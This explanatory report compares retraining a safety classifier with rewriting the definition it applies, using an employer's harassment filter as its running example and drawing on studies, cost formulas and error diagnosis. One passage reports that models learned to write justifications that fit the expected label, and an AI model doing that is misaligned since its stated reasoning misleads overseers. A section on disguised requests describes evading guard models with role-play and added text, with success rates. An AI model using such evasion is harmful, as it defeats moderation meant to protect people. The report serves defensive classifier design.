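An operator without a helpful-only model may have trouble getting any violating examples. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers generated training prompts with a commercial OpenAI model. The model's content filter blocked 90% of requests, so the developers used templates instead. The employer could face the same obstacle, because an ordinary assistant will readily write polite complaints but may decline to write a convincing threat against Karen Holt. The training data would then be weakest on the examples that show where the exemption ends.

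Using a second model to check the first one's work catches some of these errors but can introduce others. HaloGuard's developers used a model to check that translations of harmful prompts kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic and a few other languages. It would be reasonable for the employer to have someone who knows the rule read perhaps fifty examples from each new or edited class before the program multiplies them.

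### Synthetic text and real traffic

Even correctly labelled examples may not sound like the messages the classifier will judge. HaloGuard's developers found generated prompts too grammatical, too explicit and usually longer than requested. They therefore gave the generating model real prompts to imitate in tone and length, and had it write each harmful example and its harmless counterpart in the same style. The employer could supply old complaints with the names removed. A message like "karen holt AGAIN. in front of everyone. what do i even say to hr" is more useful to imitate than a tidy letter.

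Differences in style do the most damage when they coincide with the labels. An early version of HaloGuard's data contained translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and the classifier learned to treat text in non-Latin scripts as dangerous. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Adding translations of harmless prompts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The smaller released model still flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

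*Narrow Decision Models* describes a test for such shortcuts. The test trains a simple classifier only on superficial features, such as a text's length or whether it contains a certain phrase. If this classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the data contain a shortcut, and the source material goes back for rewriting. The employer could run the same test on its complaints and threats in an afternoon. It would show, for example, that nearly all the acceptable complaints begin "I am writing to".

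The test can't find a kind of message that is missing from the synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more representative of production traffic could improve their classifiers, and propose generating examples specifically to teach the intended boundary. The employer can start with the complaints that its current classifier has wrongly flagged, as long as it keeps some out of training to test the new one.

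## How do the two changes compare in accuracy, cost and speed?

The employer could stop the false flags on complaints by retraining its classifier or by giving the rewritten definition to a classifier that takes a definition as input. Few studies have tried both on the same task, and their results don't agree.

### Studies that tried both

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, compared the two changes at eBay using two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 500 test items on medical misinformation and 500 on hate speech. Each model first decided which items to remove without seeing any policy. The researchers then wrote a more permissive and a more restrictive policy for each subject. For the permissive policies they counted only items the model had removed, and for the restrictive ones only items it had allowed. The success rate is the share of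 these decisions that changed.

In one condition, the researchers put the policy in the model's prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on examples labelled under the policy, aiming for 1,500 examples per subject.

| New policy | Llama, prompt | Llama, training | Mistral, prompt | Mistral, training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical, permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% | 80.0% | 59.0% |
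| Medical, restrictive | 10.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% | 49.5% |
| Hate speech, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Hate speech, restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 11.6% |

At face value, the prompt usually wins. Training improved two of Llama's four results and made all four of Mistral's worse.

However, the scoring is unfair to training. Under a restrictive policy, the study counts every item the model had allowed as a conflict, even if the new policy also allows it. Llama had allowed 127 of the hate-speech test posts, and 99 of these were neither hateful nor offensive. Posts like these were labelled as allowed in the training data, but the success rate counts leaving them up as a failure. Llama removed 37 of the 99 with the policy in the prompt and 5 after training. It removed 24 of the 28 prohibited posts with the prompt and 22 after training. By the study's own labels, Llama was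 therefore right on 86 of the 127 posts (68%) with the prompt and 116 (91%) after training. Mistral's score of 11.6% has the same explanation. Only 14 of the 86 posts counted as conflicts for Mistral were hateful or offensive, so a model that had learned the labels perfectly would have scored 16%.

Llama's 10.2% on medical claims is also partly due to this scoring, since many of the claims it left up were true. But with the prompt, it removed only 17.2% of the false claims it had previously allowed, so the edit did have little effect there.

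The medical results are also weak because the researchers ran out of training examples. They had only 527 for the permissive policy, and most were labelled for removal, which would push a model away from permissiveness. They had 515 for Mistral's restrictive policy. Neither model is a purpose-built safety classifier, so the study is little guide to how Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard would respond.

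Barreto and colleagues also used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each training example had influenced each verdict. The new examples had generally had less influence on the verdicts that resisted the training. The researchers claim that TRAK separated resistant verdicts from changed ones well in 7 of 8 conditions, with an area under the curve of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance). Their table shows only 6 such conditions, with values of 0.749 and 0.462 in the other two.

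*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) gives stronger evidence for training. Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, train a small classifier for one rule using only synthetic examples. A language model takes the rule and a few unlabelled examples, lists the ways cases can vary, and writes cases near the boundary, each with an intended label. An "advocate" model then generates arguments for the label, and two judge models assess them. If both judges accept the label within two rounds, the example goes into the training data; otherwise the generating model rewrites it. Mazza and Levi produced 1,000 examples for each of four rules, which cover repeated messages, employees' GPS coordinates, the format of an AI agent's plans, and health advice. The table gives accuracy on items that people labelled.

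| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prompted | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

Training made a large difference for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even so, prompted GPT-5-mini beat the trained Qwen model on two of the four rules and tied with it on a third, although Mazza and Levi say that their trained models consistently outperform the prompted ones. A trained version of GPT-4.1-nano matched or beat GPT-5-mini on all four rules, but outside health advice any lead was only one or two points. The test sets have 112 to 200 items, so a two-point lead is two to four items.

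The prompted models might have done better with a full definition, since at least two of the rules were single sentences, such as "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees." When Mazza and Levi trained models on examples that had not gone through the debate, accuracy on human-labelled items fell from 85% to 58%.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) kept the models' parameters fixed and compared prompts containing the written policy of the social network Bluesky with prompts containing ten past moderation decisions for each label. On 1,000 random posts, a Gemini 3.5 model had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts violated the policy, so the two results are indistinguishable. But the examples roughly tripled the cost, and the open model Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly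 with them. An employer with a few good examples and no time to train can put them in the prompt, but they will add cost and time to every decision.

The same study found that earlier training can make a definition change less effective. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from.

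### What OpenAI reports about gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model applies several policies to each text, and the text is scored as correct only if every verdict matches the reference labels. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The models they were fine-tuned from scored about 32%, OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and its in-house Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

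The differences were smaller on two public tests. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, and gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, the two models scored 79.3% and 79.9%, below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0%.

OpenAI recommends a dedicated classifier for more complex risks if the operator can take the time to train one. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples beat gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no scores to show by how much. It recommends reasoning from a policy when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, or when good explanations matter more than speed. The employer's exemption for complaints meets at least the conditions about nuance and scarce examples.

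In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. The overhead of Anthropic's trained Constitutional Classifiers fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%, though the two companies may count differently. To keep users from waiting, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner on a conversation in the background and intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe.

A different training method may not need tens of thousands of labels. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta that read a policy and reason about it. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers that it generates itself. With a few hundred examples, this method often matched ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. On one task, 61 examples on which the untrained model gave inconsistent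 answers worked as well as the full set of 677 (F1 of 0.88 and 0.87). The method needs fewer labels but more computation, because the model generates many answers to each example and another model may have to grade the reasoning.

### Costs other than accuracy

| | New training data | Rewritten definition |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Hundreds to tens of thousands, plus a test set | A test set |
| Training | An engineer, and hours or days of GPU time | None |
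| Testing | Every category, because any verdict can move | Mainly the edited category, if each has its own prompt |
| Tokens per decision | The conversation | The conversation, the definition and any written reasoning |
| Delay per decision | Tens of milliseconds for a small classifier | Often hundreds of milliseconds or more |
| Expertise | Someone who knows the rule, annotators and an engineer | Someone who knows the rule and can write it precisely |
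| Time to effect | Days to months | Hours to days, mostly for testing |
| Explanation | A score | A cited rule, sometimes with reasoning |
| Reversal | Restore the old parameters | Restore the old text |

Collecting labels usually takes the longest. According to Liu and colleagues, policy staff at Meta first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months to apply it, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. The employer's HR staff could label the few hundred pairs it needs in a week or two.

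Models can do some of the labelling. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production system that accepts a model's label if the model is highly confident and otherwise sends the item to a person. If the person and the model disagree, a second person decides. The developers didn't replace the second person with another model, because models tend to repeat each other's labels.

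A definition change needs almost no training labels, but it still needs a test set. Neumann and colleagues warn that companies are encouraged to rely on prompts because editing a sentence looks easy, but prompts need thorough evaluation. The time spent checking counts toward the total, so if the employer spends ten minutes on the edit and three days checking it, the change takes about three days.

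The time a classifier takes per decision depends heavily on how much text it writes. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, gpt-oss-120b took 724 milliseconds to judge a user's message, and the much smaller Ministral 3B took 430–440. *BELLS-O* gives latency as the practical reason to prefer a specialised classifier for content moderation, since the best specialised and general-purpose systems detect about equally well. Hu and colleagues show that a classifier can read a policy and still be fast. Their Jev-Guard reads its policies but outputs labels directly, and a full review takes about 240 milliseconds. A fine-tuned model that writes its answers was about as accurate (93.4% against 93.7%), but its median latency was 8.8 times as high.

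The written answers help explain the classifier's verdicts. *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from a label alone whether the model applied the policy correctly. If a definition-reading classifier blocks the letter about Karen Holt and cites the rule against threats, HR can see that it misread the letter. But the reasoning isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can misstate the policy it was given, and Liu and colleagues found that some of their models learned to write justifications that fitted the expected label.

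Reversing the latest change is easy with either method if the operator has kept the old version. Undoing an older change is harder with training. If the operator makes five changes and then regrets the second, it can delete the relevant sentence from a written definition, but with a trained classifier it has to relabel or remove the relevant examples and retrain.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this problem without giving the system a definition to read. The system stores labelled past cases and classifies a new item by a vote among those that are similar enough to it. To change the policy, the operator relabels stored cases without changing the models that measure similarity. The employer could relabel its stored complaints in an afternoon, but a threat worded like a complaint might then be matched mostly with cases labelled acceptable.

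### The break-even volume

A trained classifier has a high initial cost and a low cost per decision, and a definition-reading one usually has the reverse. Let $L$, $T$ and $E$ be the costs of labelling, training and testing, leaving out any testing that both changes need. If a decision costs $c_{\text{def}}$ with the definition and $c_{\text{train}}$ without it, the two routes cost the same after $N$ decisions when

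$$L+T+E+N\,c_{\text{train}}=N\,c_{\text{def}}$$

which gives

$$N=\frac{L+T+E}{c_{\text{def}}-c_{\text{train}}}$$

Majumdar and colleagues give a recent price for $c_{\text{def}}$. They paid $17–63 to judge 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 and $26–49 with Gemini, depending on how much of the policy they included. That is about 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post, and some posts contained images.

The other inputs here are invented. The employer has two HR specialists read each of 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples at $2 per reading, so $L$ is $4,000 and $E$ is $2,000. Training takes an engineer five days at $800 a day and $200 of GPU time, so $T$ is $4,200. The trained classifier is small and costs 0.01 cents per decision. At 1 cent per decision with the definition,

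$$N=\frac{10{,}200}{0.01-0.0001}\approx 1{,}030{,}000$$

The employer has a million conversations a day, so training pays for itself in about a day. Across the full range of Majumdar and colleagues' prices, the number of conversations needed to break even, $N$, is between about 650,000 and 2.5 million. A company with 1,000 conversations a day would need between two and seven years.

The operator should compare $N$ with the number of decisions it expects before the next edit to the definition, because each edit means paying for more labels and training. A company with 1,000 conversations a day that edits its definition twice a year makes about 180,000 decisions between edits. At these prices, it should keep the definition in the prompt.

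Errors can cost more than computing. Suppose each false flag costs the employer $2 of somebody's time. If the trained classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, the extra false flags add about 0.2 cents to the cost of every decision, 20 times what running the classifier costs. The employer should add such costs to $c_{\text{def}}$ and $c_{\text{train}}$ before calculating $N$.

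Training also saves no money per decision if the trained classifier is just as large and still reads the definition. Training on each complaint with both the old and the new definition, as advised earlier, produces such a classifier. In that case, training is worth the expense only if it improves accuracy enough.

The choice of model can change $c_{\text{def}}$ substantially. *SafePyramid* (2026) compared models that apply a policy in the prompt and found large differences in cost at similar performance. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports near-frontier accuracy from a model that costs roughly 20 to 300 times less, but the test had only 56 comments. Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE, a definition-reading model with 9 billion parameters, partly to avoid the cost and delay of large models. If a cheaper model cut the employer's cost to 0.05 cents per decision, $N$ would rise to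 25.5 million, or nearly four weeks of the employer's traffic.

### Caching the definition

A definition-reading classifier normally processes the same definition again for every conversation. Caching avoids most of this work. The model computes internal values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every prompt begins with exactly the same definition, the operator or its provider can store the definition's values and reuse them. The conversation has to come after the definition, because any difference in the text invalidates the stored values from that point on. Editing the definition therefore means recomputing these values once, which takes almost no computation.

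With a definition of $D$ tokens, a conversation of $M$ tokens and $R$ tokens of written reasoning, the cost per decision is

$$c_{\text{def}}=p\,(kD+M)+qR$$

where $p$ is the price of an input token, $q$ the price of an output token, and $k$ the fraction of the normal price charged for cached tokens ($k=1$ without caching). The table assumes $1 per million input tokens, a tenth of that for cached ones, and $5 per million output tokens, which are round figures and not any provider's prices. The conversation has 500 tokens, the reasoning has 200, and the cost of training is the same $10,200.

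| Definition | Caching | Cost per decision | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 400 tokens | No | 0.19 cents | 5.7 million |
| 400 tokens | Yes | 0.15 cents | 7.1 million |
| 6,000 tokens | No | 0.75 cents | 1.4 million |
| 6,000 tokens | Yes | 0.21 cents | 5.1 million |

Caching makes a long definition nearly as cheap as a short one, so the employer needn't cut useful rulings to save money. It saves little on a short definition, and a provider may not cache a prompt that short. Length may matter less on an operator's own hardware. When Majumdar and colleagues expanded the policy from 242 words to 3,014, Gemma 4 slowed only from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

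Some systems instead select the relevant rules for each item. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), this raised a moderation system's accuracy from 46.7% to 82.1%, while false flags on harmless items rose from 6.4% to 7.1%. But the rules vary by item, so the operator can cache only the part of the prompt before them.

With the long definition cached, written reasoning makes up almost half of the remaining cost. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes a model trained to reason in its internal activations instead of in writing. It matched the F1 score of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, while using 22.4 times fewer tokens and running 12.9 times as fast. A similar reduction in output would lower the cost in the last row of the table to about 0.11 cents and raise the break-even volume to nearly 10 million.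 AdaGuard, by Feng and colleagues, decides when a policy needs written reasoning. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 88.2 on policies outside its training data, close to the 88.8 scored by a general-purpose model with 26 billion parameters.

### Training a small classifier on the larger one's verdicts

The employer can also use the definition-reading model as a teacher, a method called distillation. The teacher labels a large number of past conversations under the new definition, and the employer trains a small classifier, the student, to reproduce those labels. The teacher does most of the labelling, and the student is fast and cheap to run because it doesn't read the definition.

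da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts in seven categories and trained several kinds of student on the result. One student classifies a prompt in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. The students matched the teacher on adversarial prompts, but the teacher remained better on a test set of clean ones. The smallest student that writes its answers wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%. The test had about 600 harmless prompts, so the difference comes to about six.

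A student can even outperform its teacher. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports this in most of its tests, for a student that is 19.4 times faster and can reconstruct the teacher's reasoning on request. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes media-bias classifiers that were trained on 48,330 labels from several language models and beat those models by 5–9% on a correlation measure. One likely reason is that occasional random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels.

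Consistent mistakes in the teacher's labels don't cancel out. If the teacher doesn't apply an edit to a rule, as DynaGuard often didn't in the deletion test by Li and colleagues, the student learns the old boundary. So someone still has to check a sample of the teacher's verdicts on complaints before the student is trained on them.

In the break-even calculation, distillation mostly reduces $L$. At 1 cent each, 100,000 verdicts cost $1,000 instead of the $4,000 for human labels, and $N$ falls from about 1,030,000 to 730,000. The teacher might cost much less than that, because many past conversations can share one request and one copy of the definition. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) puts the possible saving at 80%. However, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about 900 harassing ones, so the employer should add more violations and complaints.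 In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' experiments, rebalancing the categories was the only step that made a decisive difference.

With distillation, the employer can also act before the student is ready, by putting the teacher, the definition-reading model, on all traffic as soon as the new text passes its tests and using its verdicts to train the student. Later the student can judge every conversation and pass only the doubtful ones to the teacher. If it passes on 5%, the average cost per conversation is 0.01 cents plus 5% of 1 cent, or 0.06 cents. The next edit to the definition will then immediately affect only that 5%, so the employer should send every conversation the edit might concern to the teacher until it has retrained the student.

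## Which kind of error calls for which change?

When the classifier wrongly flags the complaint about Karen Holt, the cause may be the definition, the classifier or the threshold. The employer can usually find out which by asking a few informed readers to apply the current definition to a sample of the errors.

### Asking readers to apply the definition

The readers should know the workplace, judge each case separately from one another and not see the classifier's verdicts. Each should also name the sentence in the definition that decides the case. Otherwise, HR specialists who know the company wants to allow complaints may apply an exemption that nobody has written down.

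| Readers' verdicts | Likely fault | First change |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree with each other | The text is unclear | Clarify the definition |
| They agree with the classifier | The rule is wrong | Change the rule in the definition |
| They agree with each other against the classifier | The classifier applies a sound rule badly | Add training data or use a stronger model |

Suppose three HR specialists apply the old one-sentence definition to 60 wrongly flagged complaints. They disagree on 35, all call 17 harassment, and all call 8 acceptable. The definition is at fault in the first two groups, which make up 52 of the 60 complaints, so the employer should rewrite it before paying for any training. A single complaint would have been too little evidence, because three readers guessing at random would agree a quarter of the time.

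Majumdar and colleagues used a similar procedure to label their Bluesky posts. Two annotators disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts. Discussion settled 21 of these and led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10.

The sample should not come only from appeals. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that appealed decisions often differ from decisions in general. The classifier's confidence also doesn't reliably show which cases are unclear. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* found that a model can be more confident about posts that people disagree on, such as satire and reclaimed slurs.

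Some errors have a technical cause. TSPA's guide describes decisions that were correct given the information available, which was incomplete. If the system sent the classifier the draft letter about Karen Holt without the employee's request, neither a new definition nor new training data is the right remedy. Readers should therefore judge exactly what the classifier received, and then the whole conversation. If their verdict changes, the employer should first change what the classifier receives.

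Readers can also disagree for reasons other than unclear text. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a simple model to each person's ratings to find out what that person treated as unsafe. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, so they needed better instructions. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy neither allowed nor prohibited, so the policy needed clarifying. Some disagreements reflected different values, and in those cases somebody has to decide whose view the rule should follow.

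A study at Reddit suggests that the written rules are often part of the problem. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) examined 6,760 cases in which a moderation model and human moderators had reached different decisions. A second model audited these cases and attributed 19.4% to errors by the moderation model. In the other 80.6%, it found that the rules could support the moderation model's decision. Either the rules were ambiguous or the moderators had applied a norm the rules did not contain. The true share of model errors may well be higher. The auditor only had to decide whether the rules could support a decision, which is easier than deciding what they require, and the researchers compared its judgements with people's on just 30 cases.

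If the classifier flags too many messages of every kind, or misses too many violations of every kind, the employer can test whether moving the threshold would be enough by scoring a set of correctly labelled messages. It is enough if nearly all the violations score higher than nearly all the acceptable messages. Moving the threshold would not help with the complaint about Karen Holt, which scores higher than a real threat, because any threshold low enough to flag the threat would also flag the complaint.

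### New rules and old labels

A new definition has no effect by itself on a fixed-category classifier, because fixed-category and definition-reading classifiers calculate their scores from different inputs:

$$p_{\text{fixed}}=f_\theta(x),\qquad p_{\text{reading}}=g_\phi(d,x)$$

Here $x$ is the message, $d$ is the definition, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the classifiers' parameters. The symbol $d$ does not appear in the first formula, and the definition affects $\theta$ only through the training labels. Retraining on the old labels would therefore teach the classifier the old rule again.

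The employer needs to relabel only the examples whose labels differ under the old and new definitions, but it has to find them first. It must also relabel such examples in the test set, or the new classifier's correct verdicts will count as errors under the old labels.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers apply rules they were not trained on. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains. The documents include company codes of conduct, guidance from financial authorities and professional rules for lawyers. Language models then wrote over 100,000 examples, pairing violations with harmless texts on the same topics. The table shows F1 scores for five of the 19 classifiers tested. The HR column covers rules from companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA.

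| Guard model | Messaging | HR | Finance | Law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 69.5 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's text moderation service | 11.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's service has no category for insider trading or forged evidence, so its scores of zero are unsurprising. Llama Guard 4 caught only 24% of the HR violations. Scores also varied within a domain. On Instagram's rules, the 19 models averaged 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity.

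Granite Guardian may have done well on HR rules because its training covered similar ones, as Kang and colleagues suspect. A good result on this test can therefore reflect overlap between the new rules and a model's training, as well as the model's ability to adapt. Some of the misses may come from high thresholds for flagging content, since on social media the models' average precision was 0.70 and their average recall was 0.48. Kang and colleagues did not compare thresholds, because many commercial services return no score to apply one to.

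Later tests focused more on guard models that accept an operator's rules. Feng and colleagues found that DynaGuard caught 67–69% of violations on DynaBench, where Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught only about 2%. DynaGuard's developers also wrote DynaBench, which probably helped its score. Li and colleagues used a benchmark of rules for web agents that none of the models they tested had been trained on. Google's ShieldGemma had an F1 of 35%, Llama Guard 3 had 60% and the smaller DynaGuard had 77%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did best with 88%.

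Even the strongest models often fail to apply a list of rules completely. *SafePyramid* gave models a conversation and about 16 independent rules and asked which rules the conversation violated. GPT-5.5 named exactly the violated rules in 54.0% of cases, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so in 38.6%. A typical conversation violated five or six rules, so naming them all is much harder than giving a single yes-or-no verdict.

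### Complaints about managers

The employer rewrites the definition first, because the old text was at fault in most of the 60 complaints. Suppose the three specialists apply the new text to the same complaints and agree that 57 are acceptable, but a classifier that reads the definition still flags 20 of those. The text is now clear, so adding more exemptions is unlikely to help.

The employer should then give the same definition and the 20 complaints to a stronger model. If that model judges them correctly, the employer can use it directly or train the current classifier on its verdicts. However, the stronger model may make the same mistake. *SafePyramid* found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only attributed it to somebody else or had denied it. A model could similarly treat a manager's insult as the employee's own when she quotes it in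 a complaint. If the stronger model does this, the employer needs training pairs, such as a complaint that quotes an insult and a message that uses the same insult to attack someone.

If the classifier starts missing threats after the definition is edited, the exemption is too broad and the definition needs another edit. A fixed-category classifier needs both new training data and a rewritten definition from the start.

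### Violations missed in one language

If the classifier catches threats in English but misses them in Polish, the first remedy to try is more Polish training data. That data should include acceptable messages as well as threats, so that the classifier doesn't learn to associate Polish with harassment.

A quick check is to translate the missed Polish threats into English and score them again. If the classifier flags the translations, it can apply the rule but has trouble with Polish. If it still misses them, Polish is probably not the cause, and the employer should ask the readers whether the definition covers such threats.

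The readers must know Polish well. If they disagree about the Polish originals, the definition may be unclear about local insults or jokes. The employer then needs to add rulings on these cases to the definition before anyone can label the training data consistently.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found both kinds of problem in a study of sexism in several Arabic dialects. Three annotators labelled each comment. Where they disagreed, models differed from the majority label on 30–45% of comments, and much of this may be genuine disagreement about what is sexist. The clearest model errors were false flags. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged many comments that all three annotators considered acceptable, such as religious advice about modesty, even with the annotators' definition in its prompt. Clarifying the definition might help with the contested comments, but the errors on unanimous ones call for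 new training data or another model.

### Disguised requests

An employee might hide a threat in a role-play or add text intended to confuse the classifier. If readers agree that the message is a threat under the current definition, the employer should train the classifier on threats disguised in these ways, and on harmless messages that contain similar role-play or added text.

Kang and colleagues measured this weakness separately. They took violations that five of the strongest guard models had all flagged and added text designed to evade detection. Averaged across domains, the attacks succeeded 20% of the time against WildGuard and 93% against Granite Guardian (5B). The rules had not changed, so the definition did not cause these errors.

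The diagnosis is wrong if the readers can't find the threat either. They may need earlier messages that the classifier never received. In Kang and colleagues' tests on code and cybersecurity, nearly all the models did better on conversations than on single messages, possibly because conversations provide more context.

The definition and the training data must both change when people use a gap in the definition to disguise harmful text. For example, if employees phrase threats as complaints, the definition must exclude threats from its exemption for complaints, and the training data must include threats phrased this way.

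### A new category without examples

Suppose the employer decides to prohibit using the assistant to secretly track a colleague's movements. The employer has no examples of this use, so it should write a full definition and use a classifier that takes a definition as input.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives an idea of how much the policy text matters without training. It describes a guard that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data. With a full written policy in its prompt, the model judged 96.8% of 927 test prompts correctly. The same model scored 64.6% with a one-line instruction and 61.4% with irrelevant text as long as the policy, so the improvement came from the policy's content rather than its length. This task is narrower than judging people's intentions, so an employer shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

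The employer can test its definition on invented messages, such as a request for a colleague's shift times to arrange a handover and a request for the same times to follow her home. If readers disagree about which messages fit the definition, the definition needs rewriting. If they agree but the classifier gets the messages wrong, the classifier needs training data or a stronger model.

A fixed-category classifier needs generated examples of a new category from the start. A small classifier that selects messages for a second classifier, which reads a written definition, needs them too, because otherwise it may never pass on messages in the new category.

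### Two customers with different rules

Suppose the assistant's supplier also serves a school that wants to block every insult about a named teacher, even one quoted in a pupil's complaint. The employer wants to allow such complaints. A classifier that receives only the message can't satisfy both customers, so the supplier should put each customer's definition in the prompt. Feng and colleagues describe the same problem with AI agents, where one customer's policy allows the agent to send a document and another's forbids it.

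The supplier can check this remedy by giving the classifier the same complaint with each definition. If the verdict doesn't change, the supplier also needs to train the classifier on complaints paired with each definition. The definitions must be precise. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that if a policy vaguely prohibits "offensive content", a model can learn the labels from general ideas of what is offensive, without learning to follow the policy's wording.

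If both customers would rank messages in the same order but one is stricter, the supplier can keep one definition and give each customer a separate threshold.

### A legal change on a fixed date

Suppose a new law will require the employer, from 1 March, to treat threats to report a colleague's immigration status as harassment. The employer should have its lawyers write the new definition and then schedule the remaining work to meet that date. If it uses a classifier that reads a written definition, it can finish testing in February and replace the old definition on 1 March.

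With a fixed-category classifier, the employer must write or find new examples, relabel any old ones that the law affects and retrain before the deadline. Liu and colleagues' account of labelling at Meta suggests that several thousand expert labels can take months. The employer should keep using the old classifier until 1 March, since the new one would enforce the law early. If the new classifier isn't ready by then, a definition-reading model can judge the affected messages until it is.

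If the lawyers disagree about sample messages, the employer has to settle how it will interpret the law before more training data can help. If they agree, but the classifier that reads the definition still doesn't flag the threats after the employer rewrites it, the classifier needs training as well. The employer should record which version of the definition applied to each verdict, so that it can later judge a conversation by the rules in force at the time.

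### Exceptions and unwritten rules

Each remedy can cause problems if the employer applies it one error at a time. For example, the employer might edit the definition to exempt complaints to HR, then complaints to union representatives, then exit interviews, and later add that none of these exemptions covers complaints in the team chat. Each edit fixes the latest error, but together the edits make the definition harder to apply.

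*SafePyramid* tested this by adding exceptions and conditional requirements to its lists, which grew from about 16 rules to 29. GPT-5.5's share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.0% to 35.3%, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's fell from 38.6% to 2.0%. The longer lists may explain some of the drop. But when gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already gathered, it got 42.3% exactly right, so it seems to have had more trouble combining the rules than understanding them. A common mistake was to apply an exception because of one phrase while ignoring context that ruled it out. A classifier could similarly pass a threat because it contains the words "my manager".

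The employer should therefore replace a group of exceptions with the reason they share, such as "describing or reporting a person's conduct is not harassment". O'Herlihy and Català's other experiment supports this. An auditing model reviewed 37,286 decisions from the forum r/AskReddit with three versions of the same rules. It found 18.2% ambiguous when given only the rules' titles, 8.8% with short descriptions, and 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. The short descriptions produced most of the improvement. O'Herlihy and Català add that some vagueness is deliberate, because very specific rules can create loopholes and moderators need room for judgement in new situations. The employer's "review" label leaves room for that judgement.

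Training data can introduce rules that nobody approved. Suppose an engineer collects acceptable complaints from HR's records and examples of harassment from the team chat. The classifier may learn that any complaint in the team chat is harassment. It may then block an employee who asks colleagues whether they witnessed an incident, even though the definition doesn't prohibit that question.

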